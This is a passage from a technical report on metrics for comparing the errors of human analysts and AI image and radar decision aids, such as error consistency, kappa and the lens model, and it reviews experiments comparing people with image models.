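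The word "ceiling" is slightly misleading because a machine can exceed it. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest error consistency with people that any set of answers could achieve on a standard collection of distorted pictures. The maximum was 0.674, while people averaged 0.43 with one another. The maximum is probably higher because an observer that fails where most people fail can agree with each person more than people agree among themselves. A machine would need an accuracy of 67 percent to reach it. As accuracy approaches 100 percent, the highest attainable error consistency falls to zero, so an almost perfect decision aid cannot also make human-like mistakes.

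The formulas apply to any set of labelled inputs, including radar tracks. The ceilings are harder to apply to other tasks because they come from people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 everyday categories. An imagery unit would have to measure its own ceilings.

### When kappa misleads

Kappa still depends partly on accuracy. Suppose the machine gets 190 of the 200 images right while the person still gets 160. Their errors overlap as much as possible if all 10 of the machine's errors are among the person's 40. The observed agreement is then 0.85 and the expected agreement 0.77, so kappa is only 0.35. An investigator might read that as weak alignment, even though the person also got every image wrong that the machine did.

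The same gap of 15 percentage points limits kappa less when accuracies are near 50 percent. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) derive an upper limit on kappa of (1 − d)² ÷ (1 + d²) for two observers whose accuracies differ by d. The limit is 0.71 for a 15-point gap, and the observers can reach it only if one accuracy is as far above 50 percent as the other is below it. Kappa is always zero if one observer is perfect and the other is not, and it is undefined if both are perfect, because the formula then divides by zero.

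Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer each observer gave. If the analyst calls a bus a "truck" and the machine calls it a "van", error consistency counts the pair as agreeing. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* and propose a second score, misclassification agreement, which is a kappa computed on the labels of only the items that both observers got wrong.

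Researchers can also compute kappa on the labels for all the items. Expected agreement is then the chance that the two would give the same label if each kept its usual proportions of labels but assigned them independently. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers a third option, called CAPA. It counts only matching labels as agreement and accounts for the lower chance that two wrong answers will match when there are more wrong answers to choose from. The full version uses the probabilities that models give to each option, but CAPA can also be applied to plain labels.

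The table uses the first example again, with 16 shared errors. It assumes that there are four classes and that each observer uses all four equally often, both overall and on the shared errors.

| Shared errors with the same wrong label | Error consistency | Kappa on labels | Misclassification agreement | CAPA on plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 0.25 | 0.57 | −0.33 | 0.08 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
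| 16 of 16 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Error consistency is the same in every row. Kappa on the labels changes a little but stays high because the 136 answers that both observers got right necessarily match. This kappa would be about 0.54 even if the errors were independent. Unlike error consistency, it needs no ground truth, so it can describe how often an analyst and an aid conflict in operational use.

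Misclassification agreement changes most, but it is calculated from only 16 images. It is also slightly too high when there are four classes. Two observers who choose at random among the three wrong labels will match a third of the time, but the formula sets chance agreement at a quarter, so they score 0.11 instead of zero. This effect almost disappears with 16 classes.

The two kinds of error score can give opposite results on real data. When Xu and colleagues (2026) compared people with one another, they found that people viewing low-contrast pictures agreed strongly on which pictures were hard but agreed little on the wrong answers. One of the warping distortions had the reverse effect. The researchers suggest that mild damage to an image often creates a "false lead" by hiding the true class and pointing to one particular alternative.

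When targets are rare, percent agreement can be high even if the two readers mostly mark different frames. Suppose an analyst and a detector each mark 30 of 1,000 frames as containing a launcher, but only 10 of those frames are the same. They agree on 960 frames, or 96 percent. Two readers who each marked 3 percent of frames at random would agree on about 94.2 percent, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.31.

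*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), a medical study, reports raw agreement, kappa and a version of kappa that is less sensitive to how common each label is. With two labels, this last measure is twice the raw agreement minus one, which gives 0.92 for the launchers. An operations room would probably learn more from the counts. Together the two marked 50 different frames, but they both marked only 10 of these.

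### How many images a comparison needs

For years, researchers usually reported error consistency as a single number. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to add a confidence interval by bootstrapping. In the first example, a computer would draw 200 images at random from the original 200, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It would then calculate kappa for the new sample and repeat the process thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95 percent of the resulting kappas.

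For the first example, the interval would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.4. The errors probably coincide more often than chance predicts, but the interval is too wide to tell whether the overlap is slight or close to the level found between people. Even with 400 images, Klein and colleagues find intervals about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference that earlier work reported between human-human and human-machine consistency. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and images on which accuracy is around 75 percent, and no higher than 90 percent. When accuracy is nearly perfect, small samples also lower the estimate, because in some of the redrawn samples one observer makes no errors and kappa becomes zero.

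Klein and colleagues applied the method to a benchmark that compares 52 image models with people. They still found that people's errors resemble one another's more than they resemble the models'. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours. If a military buyer chose between two detectors because one had a slightly more "human" score, that difference could easily be noise.

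Most of these intervals also leave out variation between people. Athreya and Malladi resampled the images but kept the same ten observers, even though kappa between pairs of those observers ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The German medical study also kept its panel of physicians fixed. Testing a decision aid on thousands of images with three analysts would give a result that is precise for those three but much less certain for the rest of the unit.

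Klein and colleagues also give kappa a more concrete meaning. Imagine that the machine copies the person's result, right or wrong, on a share c of the images, and is right or wrong at random on the rest. If the two have the same accuracy, then

observed agreement = c + (1 − c) × expected agreement

Putting this into the formula for kappa gives κ = c. Kappa would be 0.25 if the machine copied a quarter of the person's results. In the first example, it would copy 10 of the person's 40 errors and share another 6 by chance, which adds up to the 16 in the table.

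The copying is only a model, since fog or a bad camera angle can make the same images hard for two observers who have never been in contact. In service, however, an analyst who sees the machine's label first may actually copy it, and kappa cannot distinguish the two situations.

When the person and the machine differ in accuracy, the meaning of kappa depends on which one is assumed to copy the other. Suppose the person is right on 80 percent of images, the machine is right on 95 percent, and kappa is 0.35. That result is equally consistent with a machine that copies 25 percent of the person's results and a person who copies 84 percent of the machine's. The ambiguity disappears if people get exactly half the images right, so Klein and colleagues recommend aiming for that level when comparing machines of different accuracies with people. This conflicts somewhat with their general advice to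 aim for 75 percent.

### Differences of degree

Labels don't show how sure the person or the aid is. If an aid gives "hostile" a probability of 0.51 and an officer gives it 0.49, their labels for the aircraft differ even though their probabilities are almost the same. Wen's account of human-AI conflict offers one measure for the labels and another for the probabilities.

The first represents each reader's label as a list of numbers, with a one for the chosen class and zeros for the rest, and subtracts one list from the other. The result is all zeros if the labels match. The second measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities by their cross-entropy:

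cross-entropy = −Σ P(x) log Q(x)

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the machine and the person give to class x, and Σ is the sum over all classes. The result is large when the machine gives a high probability to a class the person considers very unlikely.

As a measure of distance, cross-entropy has an awkward property. It is not zero for two identical readings unless both are certain. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each reading with the average of the two, M:

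Jensen-Shannon divergence = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a reading P, it equals −Σ P(x) log P(x). With logarithms to base 2, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical readings to 1 for readings with no overlap. The first row of the table uses the probabilities from the earlier radar example, in which the machine and the officer started from different priors.

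| Machine's probability of "hostile" | Officer's probability of "hostile" | Cross-entropy (bits) | Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.16 | 2.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy puts two readers who both say 0.50 further apart than two who say 0.99 and 0.95, even though the first two agree exactly. Swapping the readers in the first row changes the cross-entropy from 2.40 to 2.81 but leaves the Jensen-Shannon divergence the same. Cross-entropy also becomes infinite if the officer rules out something the machine considers possible. This is a practical problem for Wen's proposal, which allows the person's reading to be a single class with probability one.

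Xu and colleagues (2024) prefer Jensen-Shannon divergence because it is symmetric and can handle zeros. They use it to compare observers' patterns of error class by class, such as the shares of misidentified buses that each observer called trucks or vans. The comparison needs only totals, so an investigator can compare an aid with analysts who worked on different images, or with old records that list only how often each class was mistaken for each of the others. However, an investigator cannot tell from these totals whether two observers made the same mistake on the same image.

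These formulas require the person's probabilities, which are hard to obtain. Officers can state them, but may do so carelessly or inconsistently. An investigator could instead ask ten analysts and treat seven votes for "truck" as a probability of 0.7, but this measures disagreement within the group rather than how sure each analyst is. If each analyst were 70 percent sure the object was a truck, all ten might answer "truck", which would give a probability of 1.

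If an aid rates every track exactly one point higher than the officer does on a five-point threat scale, the two rank the tracks identically but never give the same rating, so kappa indicates poor agreement. Recalibrating the aid might fix this offset. *Characterising divergence between heuristic and language-model ratings of mobile user interface quality* (2026) found many such offsets when it compared language models' ratings of app screens with those from fixed rules. Removing each model's constant offset roughly doubled the average kappa, but only from 0.033 to 0.072, so most of the disagreement had other causes.

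### The evidence behind a decision

Two observers can have low error consistency even when they receive identical evidence. In the earlier signal-detection example, the machine and the person had nearly the same sensitivity, but the person's criterion was stricter. If half the frames contain a target and both observers receive the same evidence from each frame, they agree on 82 percent of frames. Their accuracies are 85 and 82 percent, so the agreement expected by chance is about 72 percent, and error consistency is only 0.35.

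Decision variable correlation aims to remove the effect of the criterion. It estimates how strongly the evidence in each image points toward one answer for each observer, then correlates the observers' estimates across images. In the example, the correlation would be 1. Earlier researchers estimated it from people's yes-or-no choices, while Qian and colleagues estimate it from activity inside brains and neural networks.

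One study compared macaques with neural networks, using existing recordings of about 100 neurons in each of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. For each pair of categories, such as boats and cars, the researchers found the direction in the neural activity that best separated the two. They treated an image's position along that direction as the evidence for one category over the other, and did the same with the next-to-last layer of each network. They then correlated the macaque and network positions within each category, because a correlation across both categories would mostly have shown that the macaque and the network could tell boats from cars. To correct for noise, they split each set of neurons or network units in half and checked how well the halves agreed.

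The two monkeys had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. The 43 networks had an average correlation of 0.29 with the monkeys, and networks that were more accurate on the standard ImageNet test tended to correlate less with them. Pairs of networks were about as similar to each other as the two monkeys were.

This conflicts with earlier work based on kappa, which had found that networks' errors resembled one another much more than people's did, and were almost unrelated to people's errors. Qian and colleagues reanalysed the answers from one of those experiments, on line drawings, and found two reasons for the difference. People were much more accurate than some of the networks, which limited how high kappa could be. The earlier researchers had also converted the networks' 1,000 classes into 16 by averaging the probabilities of related classes, which made the networks heavily favour some answers.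 Since the networks shared this bias, they made many of the same errors. When Qian and colleagues used a different method to turn the networks' activity into answers, the kappas largely agreed with their own results.

Both methods still show that networks resemble one another, or the animals resemble one another, more than networks resemble animals or people, but they give different sizes for the gap. The newer method has weaknesses of its own. It compares networks with two monkeys that were only watching, and it assumes that the brain reads its own signals in the best possible linear way. It also relies on brain recordings that nobody can obtain from an operator on duty.

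Operators have to work with a decision aid's labels, including any bias introduced when engineers turn scores into labels. Kappa captures the disagreements that result. Decision variable correlation is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether changing a threshold would remove those disagreements.

### Shared use of cues

Two readers may disagree because they give different weight to the same information. The lens model separates this cause from others, provided that someone can list and measure the relevant cues. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the model to describe how people judge things they cannot observe directly. For an air-defence officer, the cues might include an aircraft's speed, its altitude, its distance from the nearest airway and whether it answered an interrogation.

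An investigator has the officer and the aid rate the same tracks for threat. A linear regression on the cues then splits each set of ratings into a part that the cues predict and a remainder. Because both regressions use the same cues, neither remainder correlates with either prediction. The correlation between the officer's ratings and the aid's therefore has only two parts:

r = G × R₁ × R₂ + C × √(1 − R₁²) × √(1 − R₂²)

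R₁ and R₂ measure how closely the officer's and the aid's ratings follow their own regressions. G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions, and measures how similarly the officer and the aid use the cues. C is the correlation between the parts of the ratings that the regressions don't predict.

Suppose the aid follows a fixed linear rule, so R₂ is 1 and the second part disappears. Its ratings correlate at 0.60 with those of each of two officers. The first officer weighs the cues exactly as the aid does (G = 1) but applies the weights inconsistently (R₁ = 0.60). The second is very consistent (R₁ = 0.95) but uses different weights (G = 0.63). The first officer might benefit from rest or a checklist. For the second, someone needs to find out whether the officer's weights or the aid's are better.

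If neither reader follows a simple rule, a high C suggests that both respond to something the regressions leave out. This could be a cue missing from the list, such as a sudden turn toward the ship, or cues that matter only in combination.

The model has several limits. A constant offset does not change r, or any other correlation, so an aid that rates every track 20 points too high gets the same r as it would without that error. In real traffic, fast aircraft also tend to fly high, so it is hard to tell which of the two cues a reader is using. Images are even harder to analyze this way because nobody can list everything in a picture that an analyst or a network might use.

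### Similar internal organisation

Representational similarity analysis compares how two systems organise their inputs and does not require a list of cues. A researcher shows both systems the same images, records their internal activity, and calculates for each system how much the responses to each pair of images differ. With 100 images, this gives a list of 4,950 differences for each system, and the similarity score is the correlation between the two lists. The method can compare a brain with a network even though no network unit corresponds to a particular brain cell.

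A high score does not guarantee similar decisions. If most of the activity in both systems reflected terrain, season and light, the lists would correlate strongly even if one system did not register whether a truck carries a missile launcher. Qian and colleagues point out more generally that the method does not account for which features matter for the task. Two systems can score high on it and low on decision variable correlation, or the reverse. They can also organise the images identically but set different thresholds.

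Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong correlations between internal and behavioural similarity within a given set of images. But they had internal data only for machines, so their result does not show that a person and a machine with similar errors process images similarly.

Without a brain scanner, behavioural tests can still show something about how people organise images. In one of Athreya and Malladi's tasks, people and models see three objects and choose the odd one out. When people repeat the task, they match the usual human choice about 86 percent of the time, which sets a practical ceiling on scores. Guessing should give 33 percent, but a program that always chose one particular position would have scored 39 percent, because the odd object happened to appear there more often. Several small models scored about 39 percent. A similar test could show which vehicles an analyst thinks belong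 together, but not which of them the analyst would report as a target.

### Stopping the exercise to ask

An air-defence operator follows many aircraft at once and may never explicitly label most of them. Freeze probes sample the operator's mental picture of the situation. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed. The exercise stops at a moment the operators cannot predict, the screens go blank, and the operators answer questions about what is present and where, what it means, and what will happen next. The exercise then resumes.

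Investigators usually compare the operators' answers with the simulator's record of what was true. To measure divergence, they also need the machine's tracks and labels from the moment of the freeze. Suppose the simulator contains 12 aircraft. The machine has tracks for 11 of them, and the operator marks 9 of those 11 on a blank map. The operator either did not notice the other two or did not remember them. Investigators can then compare the operator's and the machine's labels for the nine aircraft. If the operator labels three of them "hostile" and the machine labels only one of those three "hostile", the simulator's record shows which labels are correct. Investigators can compare predictions in the same way with a question such as "Which aircraft will enter the exclusion zone in the next two minutes?"

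The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes measures of situation awareness as extensively studied and validated for work with automation. But freeze probes depend on memory, and an operator who knew where to find an aircraft on the screen may not remember its position. Each freeze also interrupts the work and provides only a few answers, which are not independent, so an exercise may not provide enough data for a precise kappa. The method is practical only in simulation. Operators have usually seen the machine's labels before the freeze, so their agreement with the machine may show only that they read the display. Hiding the labels in some sessions would help distinguish operators who read the machine's answer from those who reached it independently.

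Another approach is to ask people to predict what the machine will do. The National Academies list these tasks among the ways to assess a person's mental model of an AI system. Predicting an aid's output is different from agreeing with it. An operator who knows that the aid often mistakes slow helicopters for drones will disagree with it on those tracks but will expect the error. The National Academies also caution that the reliability and validity of competing measures of mental models and trust have yet to be established, and call for better ways to measure how AI biases people's decisions.

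Results from a simulator or laboratory may also not hold in real use. The same report describes an AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that was about as accurate as specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand.

### Choosing a measure

When analysts and an aid label the same images and reliable annotations exist, error consistency and kappa on the labels are usually enough. Reports should give both measures with the accuracies of the analysts and the aid, and an uncertainty interval. The other measures help explain a disagreement, or apply where there are no simple labels to compare.

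| Measure | Needs | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw disagreement | Both readers' labels for the same inputs | How often they conflict | Whether the rate merely reflects their accuracy; shared errors |
| Error consistency | Labels for the same inputs and ground truth, ideally for 1,000 or more | Whether they err on the same inputs more than chance predicts | Which wrong labels they gave; much of the overlap when accuracies differ |
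| Kappa on labels | Both readers' labels for the same inputs | Matching labels beyond chance | Which reader is right; easily distorted when one label is rare |
| Misclassification agreement | Ground truth and enough inputs that both got wrong | Whether they make the same mistake on the same input | Every input that at least one reader got right |
| Cross-entropy | Both readers' probabilities | Confident conflict | Exact agreement between uncertain readers, which does not score zero |
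| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Both readers' probabilities, or totals for each type of error | How far apart two readings or patterns of error are | Why they differ; which reader is right |
| Decision variable correlation | Internal recordings, or many yes-or-no choices | Similar evidence behind decisions, whatever the criterion | Conflicts caused by the criterion itself |
| Lens model | Ratings of many inputs and a list of measured cues | Whether readers weigh cues alike and apply the weights consistently | Constant offsets; the identity of cues left off the list |
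| Representational similarity | Internal recordings for the same inputs | Similar overall organisation of the inputs | Whether the features that matter for the decision are similar |
| Freeze probes | A simulator, willing operators and the machine's tracks at each freeze | Differences in the wider picture, including aircraft that one side missed | Knowledge that operators use but cannot recall; whether they formed their view independently |

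## Experiments that compare the mistakes of people and image models

Researchers measure error consistency using pictures that both people and models have labelled. In the standard experiment, a volunteer in a darkened room sees a picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise that cuts short further processing. The volunteer then clicks on one of 16 everyday categories, such as "chair", "dog" or "airplane". The model receives the same picture. Many models choose from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the researchers convert their answers to the 16 categories. For each picture, they record whether the person and the model were each right.

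The pictures have to be difficult, because people and models both get about 96 percent of ordinary photographs right. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) found no significant correlation between the mistakes of 15 people and those of neural networks on blurred and noisy photographs, but the people made so few mistakes that the comparison may not be reliable. Later experiments used pictures that people get wrong more often.

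### Networks that fail on the same pictures

Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in a 2020 study that compared ten people with 16 networks trained on ImageNet. The pictures were line drawings, black silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On the combined images, error consistency averaged 0.33 between two people, but 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, also scored 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with ResNet-50. On all three kinds of picture, the networks' errors matched one another more closely than people's errors did. Qian and colleagues later showed that part of the gap on line drawings came from the way Geirhos and colleagues had converted the networks' answers.

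*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 17 kinds of altered picture, 52 models and 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers. Some of the models had learned from hundreds of millions of images. The best models were now more accurate than the people, but the models still made different mistakes. Their average error consistency with people ranged from 0.14 to 0.28, while Wolff and colleagues put the average between people at 0.43. The most accurate model, Noisy Student, got 83 percent of the pictures right but had an error consistency with people of only 0.17. CLIP, which had learned to match web images with their captions, was the most human-like model and got 71 percent right.

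People were more accurate than the models on sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred pictures and images with conflicting textures. On those five kinds of picture, the more accurate a model was, the more its errors resembled people's. On the other 12, which included rotated, low-contrast and falsely coloured pictures, the models were more accurate than people, and greater accuracy did not make their errors more human-like. This difference may partly be arithmetic, since error consistency can rise further while a model is catching up with people's accuracy than after it has overtaken them.

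Training data seem to explain much of the similarity between networks. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design. To test this, they compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has a different design but was trained on the same photographs, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on versions of the photographs that looked like paintings. On line drawings, error consistency was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 but only 0.10 between the two ResNet-50s. On sketches, the figures were 0.74 and 0.44. On silhouettes, they were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.67, so shared training images cannot be the whole explanation.

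Detectors from two suppliers may miss many of the same targets if both suppliers trained on the same public collection of satellite images. A military buyer who runs the two detectors side by side to catch errors would still miss those targets.

*A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025) reports the same pattern in a very different task, in which people and networks judged the proportions of bars in charts. The networks were more accurate and agreed with one another more than with people.

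### Which conclusions survived reanalysis

Klein and colleagues reanalysed the data and still found the gap between people and models reported in 2021, but they could not confirm most of the finer distinctions between models. For example, the data cannot show that a model scoring 0.25 is really more human-like than one scoring 0.24.

The broad order of the models is more reliable. Klein and colleagues recalculated the ranking for 10,000 resampled versions of the data, and the new rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the original, which means that about 94 percent of the pairs of models stayed in the same order. CLIP probably does make more human-like errors than the models at the bottom, which scored half as much. The order of the models in the middle of the table is very weak evidence of which ones make more human-like errors. Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their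 resemblance to the brain, uses the same human answers, and any of the top ten models in that ranking could be the second best.

The gap between people and models may also be smaller than the scores make it look, because unequal accuracies lower error consistency. Two people usually have similar accuracies, but a person and a model often don't.

### Distortions that models have not seen

Blur and noise became a weaker test once models began learning from huge collections of web images, many of which are blurred or noisy. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web and applied each at five strengths. They tested 58 models and collected 11,400 answers from 19 students. The students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, much longer than in the earlier experiments, and then had two seconds to choose one of 16 categories.

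The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. The best model differs from row to row.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws everything in short, bent vertical strokes | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
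| Glitched | Shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colours | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of alternate squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with 100 to 1,200 small patches of other pictures | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| All six | | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 |

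Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the 55.2 percent in the last row is an average of the best results on each distortion, not one person's score.

People did about as well as the models when a distortion scrambled the whole picture, and they did better than every model on the strongest vertical lines. The models did much better than people when something covered the object or the brightness changed. At the highest strength, the shapes and stickers hid more than 90 percent of the object. Li and colleagues think the models probably identified some of these objects from the background that was still visible.

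The pictures contained more information than either people or models extracted. One model's accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51 to 94 percent after the researchers trained it on pictures with the same distortions. An aid trained on a particular kind of interference may therefore be able to identify things in an image that an analyst cannot.

Error consistency between the models and people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45 in the paper's chart, but from 0 to 0.4 in its main text. Both ranges are similar to those for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that models have overtaken people by using different strategies, and that their progress has not made them more human-like.

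They are probably right that the strategies differ, but their scores are weak evidence of how much. Each picture had only one human answer, so there is no measure of error consistency between people to compare the models' scores with. The paper also gives no confidence intervals for error consistency. Differences in accuracy can also keep the scores low. On the checkerboard pictures, the best model was right 98.6 percent of the time and the average person 53.1 percent. Even if the person also missed every picture the model missed, error consistency over all those pictures would be only 0.03, so a low score there mostly reflects how rarely the model fails.

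### Silhouettes and 45 models

Athreya and Malladi published a more recent comparison in August 2026. They tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on tasks based on Gestalt psychology, which studies how people group parts of an image into wholes. The models named the objects shown in 80 black silhouettes, picked the odd one out of three coloured marks, counted the colours in 40 scatterplots, and picked the odd one out of three objects in 500 sets of photographs.

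Error consistency could be calculated only for the silhouettes, because only they had both correct labels and individual human answers. The answers came from the same ten people as in the 2020 study. They were right 71.9 percent of the time, and the human-human ceiling of 0.489 comes from their answers.

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people. Four of those reached the human-human ceiling: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). The median score of the other 30 was 78 percent of the ceiling.

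Accuracy was a poor predictor of error consistency. It depends only on how many pictures a model gets wrong, not on whether people also find those pictures hard. In 37 percent of the possible pairs of models, the more accurate model had the lower error consistency with people. GPT-5.5 and ViT-B/16, a much smaller image classifier, both named 61 of the 80 silhouettes correctly, but GPT-5.5 had an error consistency of 0.510 and ViT-B/16 only 0.218.

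Four models matched the level found between people, which also contradicts the idea that machines can never err like people. Size and commercial status alone do not explain this. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, came close at 0.452. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.372, although it was more accurate than any of the four except GPT-5.4 Pro.

Eighty silhouettes are too few to establish exactly how many models pass the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 made 18 errors in all, so a handful of pictures could change its score considerably. The four models that passed also have the highest of 45 noisy scores, and luck probably helped some of them. Several others, such as Gemini 3 Flash at 0.482, fell just short of the ceiling, and the data cannot separate them from those four. The data better support the claim that some models err about as consistently with people as people do with one another than any exact count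 of such models.

A model can also be human-like on one task and not on another. BEiT, the image model whose errors on silhouettes were least like people's, was the best at counting colours, with 92.5 percent correct. On the photographs, no model matched people's usual choice of object more than 56 percent of the time, while people who repeat the task make that choice 86 percent of the time. A decision aid that makes human-like errors on vehicle outlines might therefore still group vehicles differently from an analyst.

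### Which pictures are hard, and for whom

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, looked for signs that predict which pictures people or models will get wrong, which error consistency cannot do. They used 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as "truck", "ship" and "frog". Three sets of human labels were 82 to 83 percent accurate, and 13 models were 85 to 90 percent accurate. Although the models were trained on other photographs with human labels, including the mistakes in them, they tended to make the same mistakes as one another and different ones from people.

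The researchers first sorted the pictures by how confident a model was in its answer. For every ten-percentage-point rise in confidence, the models' accuracy rose by about ten points and people's by only about one. People were more accurate than the models on the pictures where the models were least confident. Sorting the pictures by how many other models got them right gave almost the same result.

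They then sorted pictures by how long people had taken to label them, using times from a separate set of annotations. Both people and models were less accurate on the pictures that took longer, so pictures that are hard for people tend to be hard for models too. But people have little trouble with many of the pictures that are hard for models. Low confidence from a model is therefore a good reason to ask a person, while a hesitant person has less to gain from asking a model, because the model may well be inaccurate on the same picture.

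### Why different mistakes are useful

Liu and colleagues used these differences to combine people and models. They first calculated the best possible result for a pair, in which the right answer is always chosen if either member gives it. Such a pair fails only on the pictures that both members get wrong, so it can do better when their errors overlap less.

One model, trained by a standard method, was wrong on 1,504 of the 10,000 pictures. The researchers paired it with a person and, separately, with a more accurate model. The shared errors and error consistency in the table follow from the accuracies they report.

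| Partner | Partner's accuracy | Errors the partner could correct | Shared errors | Shared errors if independent | Error consistency | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 81.9% | 1,086 | 418 | 273 | About 0.1 | 95.8% |
| Second model | 90.0% | 738 | 766 | 151 | About 0.6 | 92.3% |

The person was less accurate than the second model but could correct more of the first model's errors. The two models shared about five times as many errors as they would have if their errors were independent.

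Real teams can't always tell which partner is right, so Liu and colleagues tested a simple rule that uses the model's answer when its confidence is above 0.6 and the partner's answer otherwise. Accuracy rose by 5.09 percentage points, to about 90 percent, when the partner was a person, but by only 2.37 points when the partner was the best second model. With the person, the rule achieved slightly less than half of the gain possible from always choosing the correct answer when either partner had it, partly because the rule sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

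Replacing this first model with the strongest of the 13, which was 90.0 percent accurate on its own, would have helped about as much as adding a person. But the strongest model also improved with a partner, reaching 92.7 percent with a person and 91.1 percent with another model. The researchers chose the confidence threshold by comparing results on the test pictures, which may have slightly inflated these gains.

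Human-like errors are a disadvantage in this kind of team. GPT-5.5 and ViT-B/16 were equally accurate on the 80 silhouettes, but their error consistencies imply that an average observer and GPT-5.5 both got about 13 wrong, compared with about 9 for the observer and ViT-B/16. If the correct answer were always chosen whenever either the observer or the model had it, the observer could get about 71 pictures right with ViT-B/16 and about 67 with GPT-5.5. A buyer who wants an aid to catch an analyst's mistakes should therefore prefer the less human-like of two equally accurate models, provided that someone can tell which answer to trust when the analyst and the model disagree. A fixed rule made that choice in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but a person usually makes it in an operations room.

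### Infrared, radar and overhead images

A limited search found no picture-by-picture comparisons of people and models on infrared, radar or overhead images. The closest result comes from *Overhead MNIST* (2021), which introduced a collection of very small satellite images. A human labeller correctly classified 93.9 percent of them, and a small network 90 to 99 percent, depending on the class. The labeller had the most trouble with parking lots and helicopters, and the network with storage tanks. Their weaknesses seem to differ, but totals for each class don't show whether they failed on the same images.

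The method should work on data from any sensor. The finding that accuracy doesn't show whose errors a model shares has held for photographs, distorted pictures and silhouettes, so it probably applies to other sensor data too. Networks that learned from the same data probably also tend to make errors on the same inputs whatever the sensor, though the silhouette results suggest that this tendency is stronger for some kinds of image than for others.

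The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. Most of the volunteers named familiar things after a brief look, whereas an imagery analyst is specially trained and may study a frame for minutes. People also have a lifetime's experience of seeing dogs and chairs from the ground, but they must learn to read radar images from examples, much as a network does. Their errors on radar images might therefore be closer to the network's than they are on photographs, or further away if the person and the network learned from different examples. These experiments do not show which is the case.

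The tasks also differ. In most of these experiments, each picture contained one main object, and the observer only had to name it. A drone frame may contain 20 vehicles or none, so an investigator would also have to count objects that the person or the detector never noticed. The distortions used in the experiments only loosely resemble smoke, foliage or camouflage, and an enemy hiding a vehicle chooses the disguise deliberately.

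An imagery unit could run its own comparison. Several analysts would label the same frames independently, before seeing the aid's output, and someone would establish the right answers from other evidence. Each analyst would need to label at least 1,000 frames, Klein and colleagues' minimum, for each of infrared, radar and ordinary video. The unit would also need to retest the aid after every software update, because an update can change which mistakes it makes. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most human-like model on the silhouettes. Its successor, Opus 4.7, was slightly more accurate, but its error consistency with people was only 0.329.

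## Experiments that alter the image to find what each side relies on

Comparing errors shows that people and networks find different images hard, but not why. To look for the cause, researchers change one thing about an image and see whose answer changes. If blurring a drone frame changes the detector's answer but not the analyst's, the detector probably depended on fine detail that the analyst did not need. Researchers can also remove one kind of information, replace it with information about another object, or rearrange parts of the image. They then compare each observer's answers with the same observer's answers on the original images, so differences in overall skill matter less.

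### Shape against texture

In the best-known experiment, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* compares how people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image recognition, classified these pictures. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers told them that there was no right answer, and did not mention shape or texture in the instructions.

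The score, called shape bias, leaves out answers that match neither object:

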